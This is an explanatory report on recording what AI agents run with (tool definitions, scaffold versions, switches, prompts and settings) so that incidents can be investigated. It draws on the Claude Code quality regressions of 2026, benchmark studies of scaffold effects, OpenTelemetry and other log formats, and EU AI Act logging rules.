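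An MCP server can notify a scaffold that its tool list has changed in the middle of a run, but scaffolds handle the notice differently. Sørnes and Zubiaga, in *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, made the code editor Zed reload its tools when the notice arrives. A user of Cursor's command-line agent reported in a forum request, *MCP*, that the agent ignored the notice until the session restarted. After the same change, the model in Zed would read the new definitions and the model in Cursor's agent would keep the old ones.

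In the new version of the protocol, dated July 28, 2026, tool lists no longer vary from connection to connection, and every list carries a hint about how long it stays fresh, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026). According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a server must not send change notices that the client hasn't requested. A scaffold that doesn't subscribe may therefore keep using a saved list after the server has changed its own, so the server's record of what it offered at the time wouldn't establish what the model read. The scaffold should log the list it put into each call and when it fetched that list.

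### Why a tool's name does not identify its definition

The Model Context Protocol specification identifies each tool by a unique name, but names can be unique only within one server. Different servers often use the same names, and *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reported 73% repeated tool names in its study of MCP servers.

Even on one server, a tool with the same name can behave differently from one release to the next. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, tested two releases of GitHub's MCP server. Both accept a call to `create_repository` that gives only the new repository's name, but version 1.3.0 creates a public repository and version 1.4.0 creates a private one. A log of only the tool's name and arguments would look the same in both cases.

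A tool's definition may also change after the model writes a call but before the call runs. The call contains only a name and arguments, so it runs under the new definition. Kim and Kang showed this with an invented tool whose default recipient changed while GPT-5.6 Sol's call was waiting for permission. All 12 delayed calls went to the new recipient. If a company rolled GitHub's server back from 1.4.0 to 1.3.0 during such a delay, a person could approve creating a private repository and get a public one. A call that stated `private:true` meant the same thing under both versions, so stating important arguments explicitly protects the action and makes the log easier to read.

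Recording the full tool definition isn't always enough. Two releases of a reference server for the version-control program Git showed the model the same relevant definition, but the older one let a particular argument create a file and the newer one rejected it. For each call, the log therefore needs both the definition the model read and the version of the server that carried out the action. The server version is easier to collect since July 2026, when the protocol began recommending that servers identify themselves in every result.

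A tool's behavior can change while its server's reported version stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools drifted from their original responses, though no server's recorded version changed. Responses can also change for reasons outside the server, as when an eighth tool's responses changed because of the computer used for the measurements. These changes are another reason to log the results the agent received.

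Public registries of MCP servers can't fill the gaps. The registry studied in *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) records a server's description, packages and addresses but doesn't version its tool definitions. Periodic checks of the registry would miss many changes even to the descriptions. In 89 days of data, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) found that three quarters of the entries it had observed often enough never changed. But selecting the 5% of servers with the most past changes for a new check caught only about 20% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions changed next.

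## Recording the scaffold's code version and switches

The thirty-second limit that led the invoice agent to pay twice is a line in the scaffold's code, and it appears in no prompt, tool definition or model setting. If the developer had cut it from two minutes the week before, the prompts of an ordinary run would look the same, and an investigator could find the change only by comparing versions of the code or its settings.

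### What the scaffold controls

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions that scaffold builders make, mostly in code and rarely documented. Joshi drew them from his own desktop scaffold and from manual tests of ten others, so the list leans towards his design. The table below applies the main kinds of decision to the invoice agent. The changes in it are invented, and none of them alters the model, the system prompt or the tool definitions.

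| Part of the scaffold | A change | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Context assembly and trimming | Keep the last ten tool results instead of all of them | In a long run, the model no longer sees that it has already paid an invoice |
| Tool execution and retries | Repeat a failed call automatically | The bank receives two payment requests although the model wrote one |
| Output parsing | Repair a tool call that broke off halfway | An amount of 8200 that broke off after "82" becomes a payment of €82 |
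| Filters and permission checks | Raise the amount that needs a person's approval from €5,000 to €10,000 | Nobody sees the second payment of €8,200 before it goes out |
| Stopping rules | Lower the step limit from 100 to 50 | The run ends with half the invoices unpaid |
| Calls to further models | Let a cheaper model read the invoices | The main model pays a misread amount |

Several layers can retry the same request. If the network library tries each request up to three times, and the scaffold tries each tool call up to three times, one payment request from the model can reach the bank nine times. A log of the model's tool calls would show only one payment. The scaffold should therefore log every attempt and the layer that made it.

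The log should also record why a run ended. Joshi points out that without this, runs that finished look the same as runs that were cut off. His own scaffold displayed and stored a partial answer as a complete reply when the connection closed before the model had signalled the end. He applied a 30-item checklist to the scaffold and found that it met 11 items and failed 14, with five untested. An outside assessor would probably not have scored it higher.

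Each call to another model needs its own configuration record, as the call that writes a summary does. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Claude Code users complained on Reddit that it hands tasks to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expect, and that only the verbose logs show this. One added that in an automated pipeline the damage may not surface until three tasks later.

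### What identifies a scaffold

Most software reports a release number, which identifies the package the developer published. Several other things also determine how the scaffold behaves:

| Identifier | What it fixes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Release number | The published package | Internal builds with the same number, libraries, switches |
| Source commit (the identifier of one exact state of the code in a version-control system) | The scaffold's own source code | Edits that nobody committed, and libraries |
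| Lock file (a list of the exact version of every library) | The libraries | The operating system and other installed programs |
| Container image digest (a hash of the packaged file system in which the scaffold runs) | Every file in the package | Whatever the scaffold loads after it starts |
| Feature switches | Which optional parts of the code were active | The code behind each switch |
| Settings fetched from a server | Values such as time limits, as fetched | Later values, unless the scaffold logs every fetch |
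| Experiment assignment | The variant that this user or run received | What the variant did, unless the developer keeps its definition |

A feature switch is a condition in the code that the developer can turn on or off without publishing a new release. In an experiment, the developer turns a switch on for some users and leaves it off for others. A scaffold with ten switches can run in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations under one release number.

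Suppose the invoice agent ran release 3.2 in both January and March and read its waiting time from the developer's settings server, where someone changed the value from 120 to 30 seconds in late February. The release number, commit, lock file and image digest would all match, and the finance director would wrongly conclude that the agent that paid twice was the one she had tested. The scaffold has to log the values it uses during each run, because by June the server may hold only the current ones.

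Programs outside the scaffold's source can also affect results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, found that two scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, gave the agent a different copy of Node from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grader then crashed. An image digest would have identified the agent's copy if it was part of the image, but a source commit would not have.

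Developers also release new versions very often. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted an average of ten releases a week for the coding agent Qwen Code, 12.4 for OpenAI's Codex and 18 for OpenCode. Most such agents update themselves or prompt their users to update. A version noted at installation could be several releases out of date by the end of the week, so the scaffold should log its version with every run.

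### The Claude Code regressions of March and April 2026

In early March 2026, users began to report that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes to Claude Code's scaffold, which also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The API and the way Anthropic served the models had not changed, so regular probes of the API would have shown no change, and a log of model names would have listed Opus 4.6 both before and after the scaffold changes.

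| Dates in 2026 | Changes in force |
|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Lower default effort |
| March 26 to April 6 | Lower default effort and a bug that discarded reasoning |
| April 7 to 9 | The bug |
| April 10 to 15 | None, for users who had installed the fix |
| April 16 to 19 | An instruction to write less |
| From April 20 | None |

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and was much faster on most tasks. Claude Code explained the change in a dialog, and Anthropic later made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed at medium. On April 7, Anthropic reversed the change, which it called the wrong trade-off.

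The effort value in the outgoing request would have revealed this, since Claude Code sends its default to the API explicitly. Anthropic had that value, and so did any customer who captured requests. Other customers had to rely on what the program displayed, which a team running Claude Code unattended may never have seen.

**The bug that discarded reasoning.** Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so that the model can consider why it made its previous edits. The API also caches recently processed input, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour's idleness the cached input is gone, and the API has to process the whole conversation again. On March 26, Anthropic tried to make that one request smaller by clearing old reasoning from it. Because of a bug, once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request caused the API to keep only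 the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current piece of work was lost.

Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools. The deletions also made each request miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment on Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) estimated that he spends more time in sessions left idle for an hour or more than in fresh ones.

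Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug appeared only in stale sessions, and it had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One was an internal test of how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public build. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10 in version 2.1.101.

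Customers who logged complete requests could have seen the instruction to clear reasoning repeated in call after call. The saved conversation alone might have looked normal, because the API deleted the reasoning. With each answer, the API also returns the number of input tokens read from the cache. That number should recover after the first request of a resumed session, so a count that stayed low would have been another clue. Only Anthropic could have logged the experiment assignments, which would have let its engineers sort sessions by variant and perhaps notice that the complaints came mainly from users without the new display.

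Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so when Anthropic released it on April 16, it also added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20 in version 2.1.116.

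Comparing the system prompts in requests from April 15 and April 17 would have revealed the new line. That would have been news to customers, one of whom complained in a discussion quoted by InfoQ that Anthropic should at least announce such changes. Anthropic already knew the text but had no measurement of its effect. Such a small drop is hard to measure. If the change lowers a model's success rate from 70% to 67%, a test needs about 3,750 separate tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a trial on 300 invoices would probably miss the drop.

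InfoQ also cites a Reddit user who found brevity instructions in the prompt after the announced reversal. The phrases the user listed, such as "short and concise", differ from the line Anthropic quoted, so both accounts may be correct. A saved copy of the prompt is more reliable evidence of what it contained than a release announcement.

At the time, users mostly had evidence of symptoms. Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 Claude Code session files and reported that Claude had moved from researching first to editing first, with shallower reasoning. Her findings fit Anthropic's explanation, though Anthropic did not confirm all of them. She could not have determined from them which change was responsible between March 26 and April 6, when two were in force.

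Anthropic has since promised to run broad evaluations for every system prompt change, have more staff use the public build, and gradually roll out changes that might reduce intelligence. During a gradual rollout, two customers can run different configurations on the same day, so logging the experiment assignment becomes more important.

### Scaffold effects with the model held fixed

Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on 50 programming tasks, twice each, using the same self-hosted model throughout. This is the closest experiment to the furniture maker's situation, in which one scaffold changes over time. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend, but average tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones.

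They attribute the changes in success rate to the releases, but chance probably accounts for much of the variation. Two runs of the same task with the same release gave different results 12.3% of the time, which implies a chance error of about 2.5 points in each release's success rate. With errors of that size, the success rates of 35 identical releases would span roughly 10 points, compared with the 16 observed.

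Version 0.1.5 of the scaffold came out one day after version 0.1.4 and solved the same 26% of tasks, but it used 52% more tokens and made 10.6 tool calls per task instead of 7.3. The release included rewritten search tools and a new format for tool results, and every change had passed the project's automated checks. An operator who recorded both the release number and the token count could identify the day such a change occurred. The comparison doesn't show which of the six merged changes caused the increases.

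ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found a far larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives one model's scores under two scaffolds in September 2026. The Standard scaffold lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations with OpenAI's own method.

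| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. Within a row, the model, the effort and the games are the same, so the 36-point gap at maximum effort is due to the scaffold, apart from chance. This comparison does not separate the effect of the preserved reasoning from that of the compression. The effect of effort also depends on the scaffold. Scores ranged over 45 points under the Standard scaffold but only about three under the Provider Adapter, where they had almost no room to rise. A log that recorded the effort but not the scaffold version would therefore be a poor guide to this model's performance.

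OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar result in July for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and compressing long conversations raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in the outcome, but ARC Prize's later figures are consistent with its result. The Claude Code bug also discarded reasoning, though the loss may do less harm in programming, where an agent can reread its files.

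People easily leave out the scaffold when they repeat such results. Astra's 99.9% circulated widely alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard scaffold. TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made the same comparison.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, it compares a scaffold built for the task with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a set of programming tasks and in nine of 12 on a set of research-reproduction tasks. In later results from the same leaderboard, cited in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the programming tasks with the specialised scaffold and 34%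 with the general one.

These comparisons measure the effect of the scaffold as a whole. Because the two scaffolds differ in prompts, tools and control logic, the results do not show which part a developer should change. Another comparison on the leaderboard varies the model as well. On a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 with the scaffold SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 for nearly the same accuracy, so the difference in cost cannot be attributed to the scaffold alone. A scaffold can also have a serious fault that its name does not reveal. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard their results for one customer-service scaffold after finding in its logs that its built-in examples came from the benchmark.

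Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used the leaderboard's data to ask how far a ranking of models would survive a change of scaffold. They calculate the reliability of a ranking on one benchmark as

*R* = *σ*²_M / (*σ*²_M + *σ*²_MT/*t* + *σ*²_MS/*s* + *σ*²_E/(*ts*))

Here *σ*²_M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. *σ*²_MT is the variance that arises because some models suit particular tasks, and *σ*²_MS is the variance that arises because some models suit particular scaffolds. *σ*²_E is the remaining variance, and *t* and *s* are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks every error term except *σ*²_MS/*s*. If *σ*²_MS is twice *σ*²_M and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, *R* cannot exceed 0.5, however many tasks the benchmark has.

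Reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for models and from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised the lowest figure only to 0.153. The individual estimates are uncertain because most benchmarks had just two scaffolds and not every model ran with each. The result for combinations is the useful one for operators, who can learn a good deal about a particular agent from a test if the agent still has the scaffold it was tested with.

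Other measurements found much smaller scaffold effects. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the choice of task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. If about half of the attempts succeed, the total variance is 0.25, so these shares imply typical differences of roughly 8 percentage points between models and 3 between scaffolds. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under the Pi scaffold and 2.6 million under mini-swe-agent. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that the scaffold had a modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work and a large one on running time.

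Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. They cite Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of an earlier version of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code. Part of the disagreement may arise because the newer benchmark compared open-source scaffolds, while Anthropic tunes Claude Code for its own models. *Beyond the Model* (2026) adds that the benefit of a complex scaffold generally shrinks as models improve. ARC Prize's results for Astra are a clear exception, so operators cannot assume that a stronger model will make their scaffold unimportant.

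An average can also hide changes in how an agent fails. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four models on 58 chains of programming tasks and compared three scaffolds with mini-swe-agent. Only five of the 12 differences in success rate were clear, and in all five the scaffold did worse than mini-swe-agent. But under the three scaffolds, GLM-5.3-Flash broke existing tests it was supposed to leave intact in 36% to 62% of chains, compared with 26% under mini-swe-agent. An operator may care more about this kind of damage than about the share of tasks solved.

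To isolate a single part, an investigator has to vary it on its own. Zhang and colleagues recommend a factorial design for comparisons of models and scaffolds, and the same design works for two changes in one release. Suppose the developer of the invoice agent shortened the waiting time and added the end-of-day instruction together. With a stand-in bank that answers after 45 seconds, the investigator runs each combination 600 times and gets these invented counts of double payments:

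| | Old instruction | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 120-second limit | 1 | 2 |
| 30-second limit | 5 | 18 |

If the two effects added up, the new release would have produced about six double payments. It produced 18, and chance would give a gap that large only about 2% of the time, so the changes probably reinforce each other and reversing either one would prevent most of the harm. She can build the two mixed versions only if the developer has kept both commits and their libraries and has recorded the two settings separately.

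## What log formats and regulations ask for

An investigator can rebuild two versions of the invoice agent only if the developer logged the necessary details months earlier. Few developers design such a log from scratch. Many use an existing format, and some must also meet regulatory requirements.

### The complete record for the invoice agent

The table below lists what a complete log of the double payment would contain. The values are fictitious, and the run takes place on Tuesday, March 3, 2026.

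| Field | Entry for the run | When the scaffold writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Run number, start time with time zone, operator, environment | 20517; 14:02 CET; furniture maker; production | Once per run |
| Name and version of the log format | Developer's own format, version 4 | Once per run |
| Scaffold release, source commit, uncommitted edits | 3.2; 9f1c07e; none | Once per run |
| Lock file hash and container image digest | Two hashes | Once per run |
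| Feature switches and experiment variant | Automatic retry off; no experiment | At the start and on every change |
| Settings fetched from a server, with the time of each fetch | Waiting time 30 seconds; approval needed above €10,000 | At the start and on every change |
| Pieces of the prompt: template, variables, instruction files | Template 12; today's date; supplier notes saved on Monday at 16:40 | At the start and on every change |
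| Tool definitions in the order the model received them, with their source | Read invoice, look up payment, pay invoice; from release 3.2 | At the start and on every change |
| Summaries that replaced earlier text | None | On every change |
| Gateway, platform, region and account | No gateway; provider's own API; EU; account 3 | On every call |
| Model name requested and model name returned | atlas-2025-11; atlas-2025-11 | On every call |
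| Settings as sent, and any applied values that the provider returned | Effort medium; token limit 25,000; temperature, top-p and seed not sent | On every call |
| Rendered prompt | A hash that leads to the stored text | On every call |
| Complete answer, response identifier, reason the model stopped | A request to pay invoice 4471; tool call | On every call |
| Tokens: input, read from the cache, reasoning, output | 2,350; 0; 410; 60 | On every call |
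| Each attempt to run a tool: arguments, layer that made it, start, end, result, tool server version | Pay €8,200 for invoice 4471; scaffold; 30 seconds; timeout | On every attempt |

The answers and tool results are events rather than configuration, but an investigator can't replay the run without them.

If the scaffold logs a field only when it changes, its value during a call is the one in the latest entry before that call. This saves space, but if an entry is lost, the field will appear to have the wrong value for every call until the next entry. To make lost entries detectable, the scaffold can number each state of the configuration and record the current number with every call. If a call refers to state 5 but the last state in the log is 4, the investigator knows that an entry is missing.

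If the scaffold doesn't send a temperature, it should log "not sent" instead of leaving the field blank, because a blank could also mean that the logging code failed.

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the most general of the existing formats. They define names and meanings for the fields of a span, which is a record of one operation with its start and end times. The code that writes spans is called the instrumentation. Each field has one of four requirement levels:

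- **Required:** the instrumentation must always write the field.
- **Conditionally required:** it must write the field when a stated condition holds.
- **Recommended:** it should write the field by default if the value is readily available.
- **Opt-in:** it writes the field only if the user turns it on.

For a model call, OpenTelemetry's text of April 2026 unconditionally required only the type of operation and the provider's name. It conditionally required the requested model name, and it required the seed if the request included one. It recommended recording the returned model name, temperature, top-p, top-k, token limit, token counts and stop reason. Recording the system instructions, messages and tool definitions was opt-in.

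If the invoice agent's instrumentation followed all these defaults, its log would show two model calls, with both model names and any sampling settings the scaffold had sent. It would also show two calls to the payment tool, the first of which timed out. Tool call arguments are also opt-in, so the investigator could not tell from this log that both payments were for invoice 4471.

The conventions have no field for the scaffold's timeout, but the failed payment's span would still record that the call lasted 30 seconds. If an earlier failed call lasted 120 seconds, the investigator could infer that someone had shortened the timeout.

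OpenTelemetry recommends recording a tool's description with each call to that tool, but makes recording the full list of tool definitions opt-in. A default log could therefore contain the payment tool's description, from which the investigator might notice that a warning had disappeared. It would not contain the status lookup tool's description, because the agent never called that tool, so the investigator could not use the log to check whether a vague description led the model to ignore it.

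### Why prompts are opt-in

OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts and answers by default because they are sensitive and often large. Storing them with ordinary monitoring data can be expensive, conflict with regulation, or expose user data to engineers who need only the operational figures.

The size argument is strong if every span repeats the whole conversation. Suppose the agent works through 200 invoices in 400 calls, starting with a prompt of 2,000 tokens and adding 500 tokens with each call. If nothing is summarised, the 400 prompts contain about 40.7 million tokens, or about 160 megabytes of text at four bytes per token. Only about 202,000 of those tokens, or 0.8 megabytes, are new. A scaffold that stores each piece once and refers to it afterwards needs about a two-hundredth of the space.

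OpenTelemetry describes three patterns for handling content such as prompts. The default is to record none. The second pattern records content on the spans, which suits test environments. The third stores it elsewhere and puts a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for production systems with a lot of data or sensitive data. This lets the developer restrict access to the prompts without restricting access to the rest of the log. However, the April text had no common way to write the reference and listed this as work still to do, so each developer has to invent one and explain it to investigators.

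Sensitivity is a much better reason for making messages opt-in than for making the other fields opt-in. A message may include an invoice with a sole trader's name and bank details, but the definition of a payment tool contains neither. OpenTelemetry does not describe tool definitions as sensitive. Its only stated reason for not recording them by default is their size, which is a weak reason for an agent with three tools.

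Turning on OpenTelemetry's fields for system instructions and messages does not guarantee an exact record. An instrumentation writes them in OpenTelemetry's own structure instead of copying the request, and it may let users shorten or filter them. An investigator who needs the exact rendered prompt should check whether the instrumentation cut anything.

The provider field does not always identify the company that ran the model. Many platforms imitate OpenAI's API, so a client library may report "openai" for a model that another company hosts. OpenTelemetry advises readers to check the model names and the server address as well.

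Many operators also keep only a sample of their spans to save money. If the furniture maker keeps 5% of runs, and the agent pays twice in one run out of 200, the log will contain about one faulty run for every 4,000 the agent makes. A sampling rule applied at the start of a call can use the requested model and the server address, but not whether the call later times out. OpenTelemetry partly addresses this by letting a developer install a function that uploads the prompts and answers, which the instrumentation should call for every span, sampled or not. The developer would still have to make that function save the model names and settings, which are otherwise lost when the span is dropped.

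### Conventions that are still changing

Greptime (2026), a database company, traces the conventions to a working group that started in April 2024. The group began with model names, token counts and response times. Version 1.37 of the conventions then replaced the separate events for each message with three combined fields, one each for the system instructions, the input and the output.

Instrumentations that used version 1.36 or earlier of the OpenTelemetry conventions should keep writing the old fields until the user switches to the new ones. Two up-to-date programs that both follow OpenTelemetry can therefore write different logs. For example, OpenTelemetry renamed the provider field from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. If the software firm switched in February, an investigator comparing its January and March logs could mistake the renamed field for a change in the agent. The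 log should include the version of the conventions it follows.

In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI into their own repository. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), written for the software vendor TrueFoundry, notes that the repository still labelled them "Development" and had no official release by August 21. OpenTelemetry no longer maintains the old pages, according to its *Moved* notice.

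OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which preserves the list of fields from the time of the move, includes a count of reasoning tokens that the April text for model calls lacked, but it still has no field for reasoning effort. An investigator could see that the model used fewer reasoning tokens in March than in January, but not that someone had lowered the reasoning effort setting.

The list also has a field for a prompt's name, but none for its version or hash. Templates 11 and 12 of the invoice agent would look identical in the log unless the developer put the number in the name. Instrumentations should now omit only the optional properties of tool definitions by default. If a tool's description is optional, the log would show that the lookup tool was available but not how the developer had described it.

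OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* at first recommended recording the returned model name on the span that covers a call to a whole agent. The later text for agents on remote services no longer lists it. One call to an agent can involve several models, so a single name could mislead. But a customer who rents a complete agent may never receive the spans of the individual model calls, and would then have only the requested model name. The agent's version is still required whenever it is available.

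OpenTelemetry also publishes conventions for particular providers. Its *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* extend and override the general ones, and include a field for OpenAI's backend fingerprint, which OpenAI now discourages developers from using.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* describes an event that holds a call's inputs, outputs and settings separately from the spans. Most of the invoice agent's record would fit naturally in this event, but it is opt-in, and Wang warns that the software doesn't support it in every programming language yet.

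### Other formats

**ATIF**, the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format, comes from Harbor, a framework for running agents on benchmarks. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* describes a single format for a run's complete history, which people can use to debug agents and train models.

**Inspect** is the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software for evaluating models. It writes one log file per evaluation, with a section for each test case.

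**Codex and Claude Code**, the coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, save each session as a text file on the user's computer. These files are mainly for resuming sessions, and the companies can change their contents with any release. The entries below describe them as of early 2026.

| Part of the complete record | OpenTelemetry | ATIF | Inspect | Codex session file | Claude Code session file |
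|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold version | If available | Required | Inspect's version and the project's Git commit | Release number | Release number on each message |
| Switches and fetched settings | No field | Free-form extra data | Arguments of the task and agent | Permission rules only | Mostly absent |
| Requested model | If available | Optional | Yes | Yes, for each turn | No |
| Returned model | Recommended | No separate field | Yes, where the provider returns it | No | Yes, with each answer |
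| Temperature, top-p | Recommended | Free-form extra data | Yes | No | No |
| Reasoning effort | No field | Optional, for each step | Yes | Yes, for each turn | No |
| System prompt | Opt-in | As a step of the run | Yes, as a message | Base instructions | No |
| Tool definitions | Opt-in | Optional | Yes, for each call | Mostly absent | No |
| Tool arguments and results | Opt-in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

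The table shows what each format can record, but programs often record less. NVIDIA's *Struct Atif Agent Info* documents a version of ATIF that requires only the agent's name and version. The model name and tool definitions are optional, as is an extra field for anything else. A log of the invoice agent could therefore follow the format without naming a model.

Even a mandatory field can contain the wrong information. NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF)* describes an exporter for runs from NeMo Flow, an NVIDIA software library. If the developer doesn't set the agent's version, the exporter records NeMo Flow's version instead. It writes "unknown" for the model if no call includes a model name, and it leaves out the tool definitions unless the developer supplies them. The invoice agent's log could therefore show the same valid version number before and after the scaffold changed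 from release 3.1 to 3.2. An investigator should compare the recorded number with the developer's list of releases before relying on it.

ATIF handles changes to the format itself better. According to NVIDIA's *nemo-flow 0.2.0*, every exported file includes the format's version, then "ATIF-v1.6", so that other programs can check whether they can read it. The version matters because the format changes quickly. By June 2026, the independent PyPI package *atif* implemented version 1.8, which can store subagents' runs inside the main agent's run.

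ATIF can also store the IDs of the exact tokens the model received, the most precise record of a rendered prompt that any of these formats allows. In practice, only developers who run an open-weight model can fill in this field.

Inspect comes closest to the complete record. For each model call, it saves the messages, tool definitions, settings and output, and an option adds the raw requests and responses. But it doesn't record every installed library or a container image digest, and it records values the agent fetches from a remote settings server only if the developer logs them.

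But Inspect is software for tests, and the invoice agent would probably use something else in daily work. Suppose the software firm ran the January trial in Inspect and logged the March payments with OpenTelemetry's defaults. Only the trial's log would contain the tool definitions, so the finance director could not tell whether the agent that paid twice was the one she approved. The developer should choose the fields first and log the same ones in testing and in daily work.

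Codex session files save the base instructions and the reasoning effort but not the name of the model that answered. Claude Code's session files save the model name that the API returned with each answer, but they leave out the system prompt and the effort. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026, a Codex-style file would have recorded the new value. Claude Code users had only the release number on each message to compare with the dates of Anthropic's announcements.

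*Agent Audit Trail* is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it. This one requires each record to include the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and a level of trust. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, so changing or deleting an old record breaks the chain. That would give the furniture maker good evidence that nobody had tampered with the entry for the second payment. It would not explain why the agent made the payment, because an action log can meet these requirements without containing a prompt or a tool definition.

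### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or filters job applications, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The requirement would cover an agent that decided which customers may buy furniture on credit, but not the invoice agent, because paying suppliers isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

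Under the Act, the "provider" of such an agent is the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, which here is the software firm. The furniture maker would be the "deployer". The company behind the language model is also a provider, but of a general-purpose AI model, and it has different duties.

**Article 12** says that a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes:

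- identifying situations that may make the system a risk or amount to a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer to monitor how the system operates

The Act does not mention model versions, settings, prompts or tool definitions here, but some of them arguably belong in the log anyway. A substantial modification is, roughly, an unplanned change after release that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Replacing the model behind a credit agent could be one, and a log that omitted the model's name would not show the change.

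One argument against reading the EU AI Act broadly is that it lists specific fields where lawmakers wanted them. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, Article 12 requires logs of the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. That list omits the version of the recognition model. A cautious developer would still follow the broader reading, since model names take up little storage, but the text doesn't clearly require anyone to log a system prompt.

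**Annex IV** is much more specific about versions, but it governs the technical documentation rather than the log. The provider has to describe:

- the system's version and how it relates to previous versions
- the versions of relevant software or firmware, and any requirements for updating them
- how it used or modified pre-trained systems and tools from third parties
- the system's design, architecture and main design choices
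- the changes it planned in advance, and the relevant changes it made during the system's life
- its tests, with dated and signed reports

The scaffold's release clearly belongs here, and the language model's name almost certainly does. The system prompt and tool definitions could count as part of the design, although Annex IV doesn't name either.

Documentation can't replace the log because it describes what the provider intended and goes out of date as soon as someone changes a value on the settings server. Only a log of the values in force would show which settings the credit agent used to assess each applicant.

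Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to each keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

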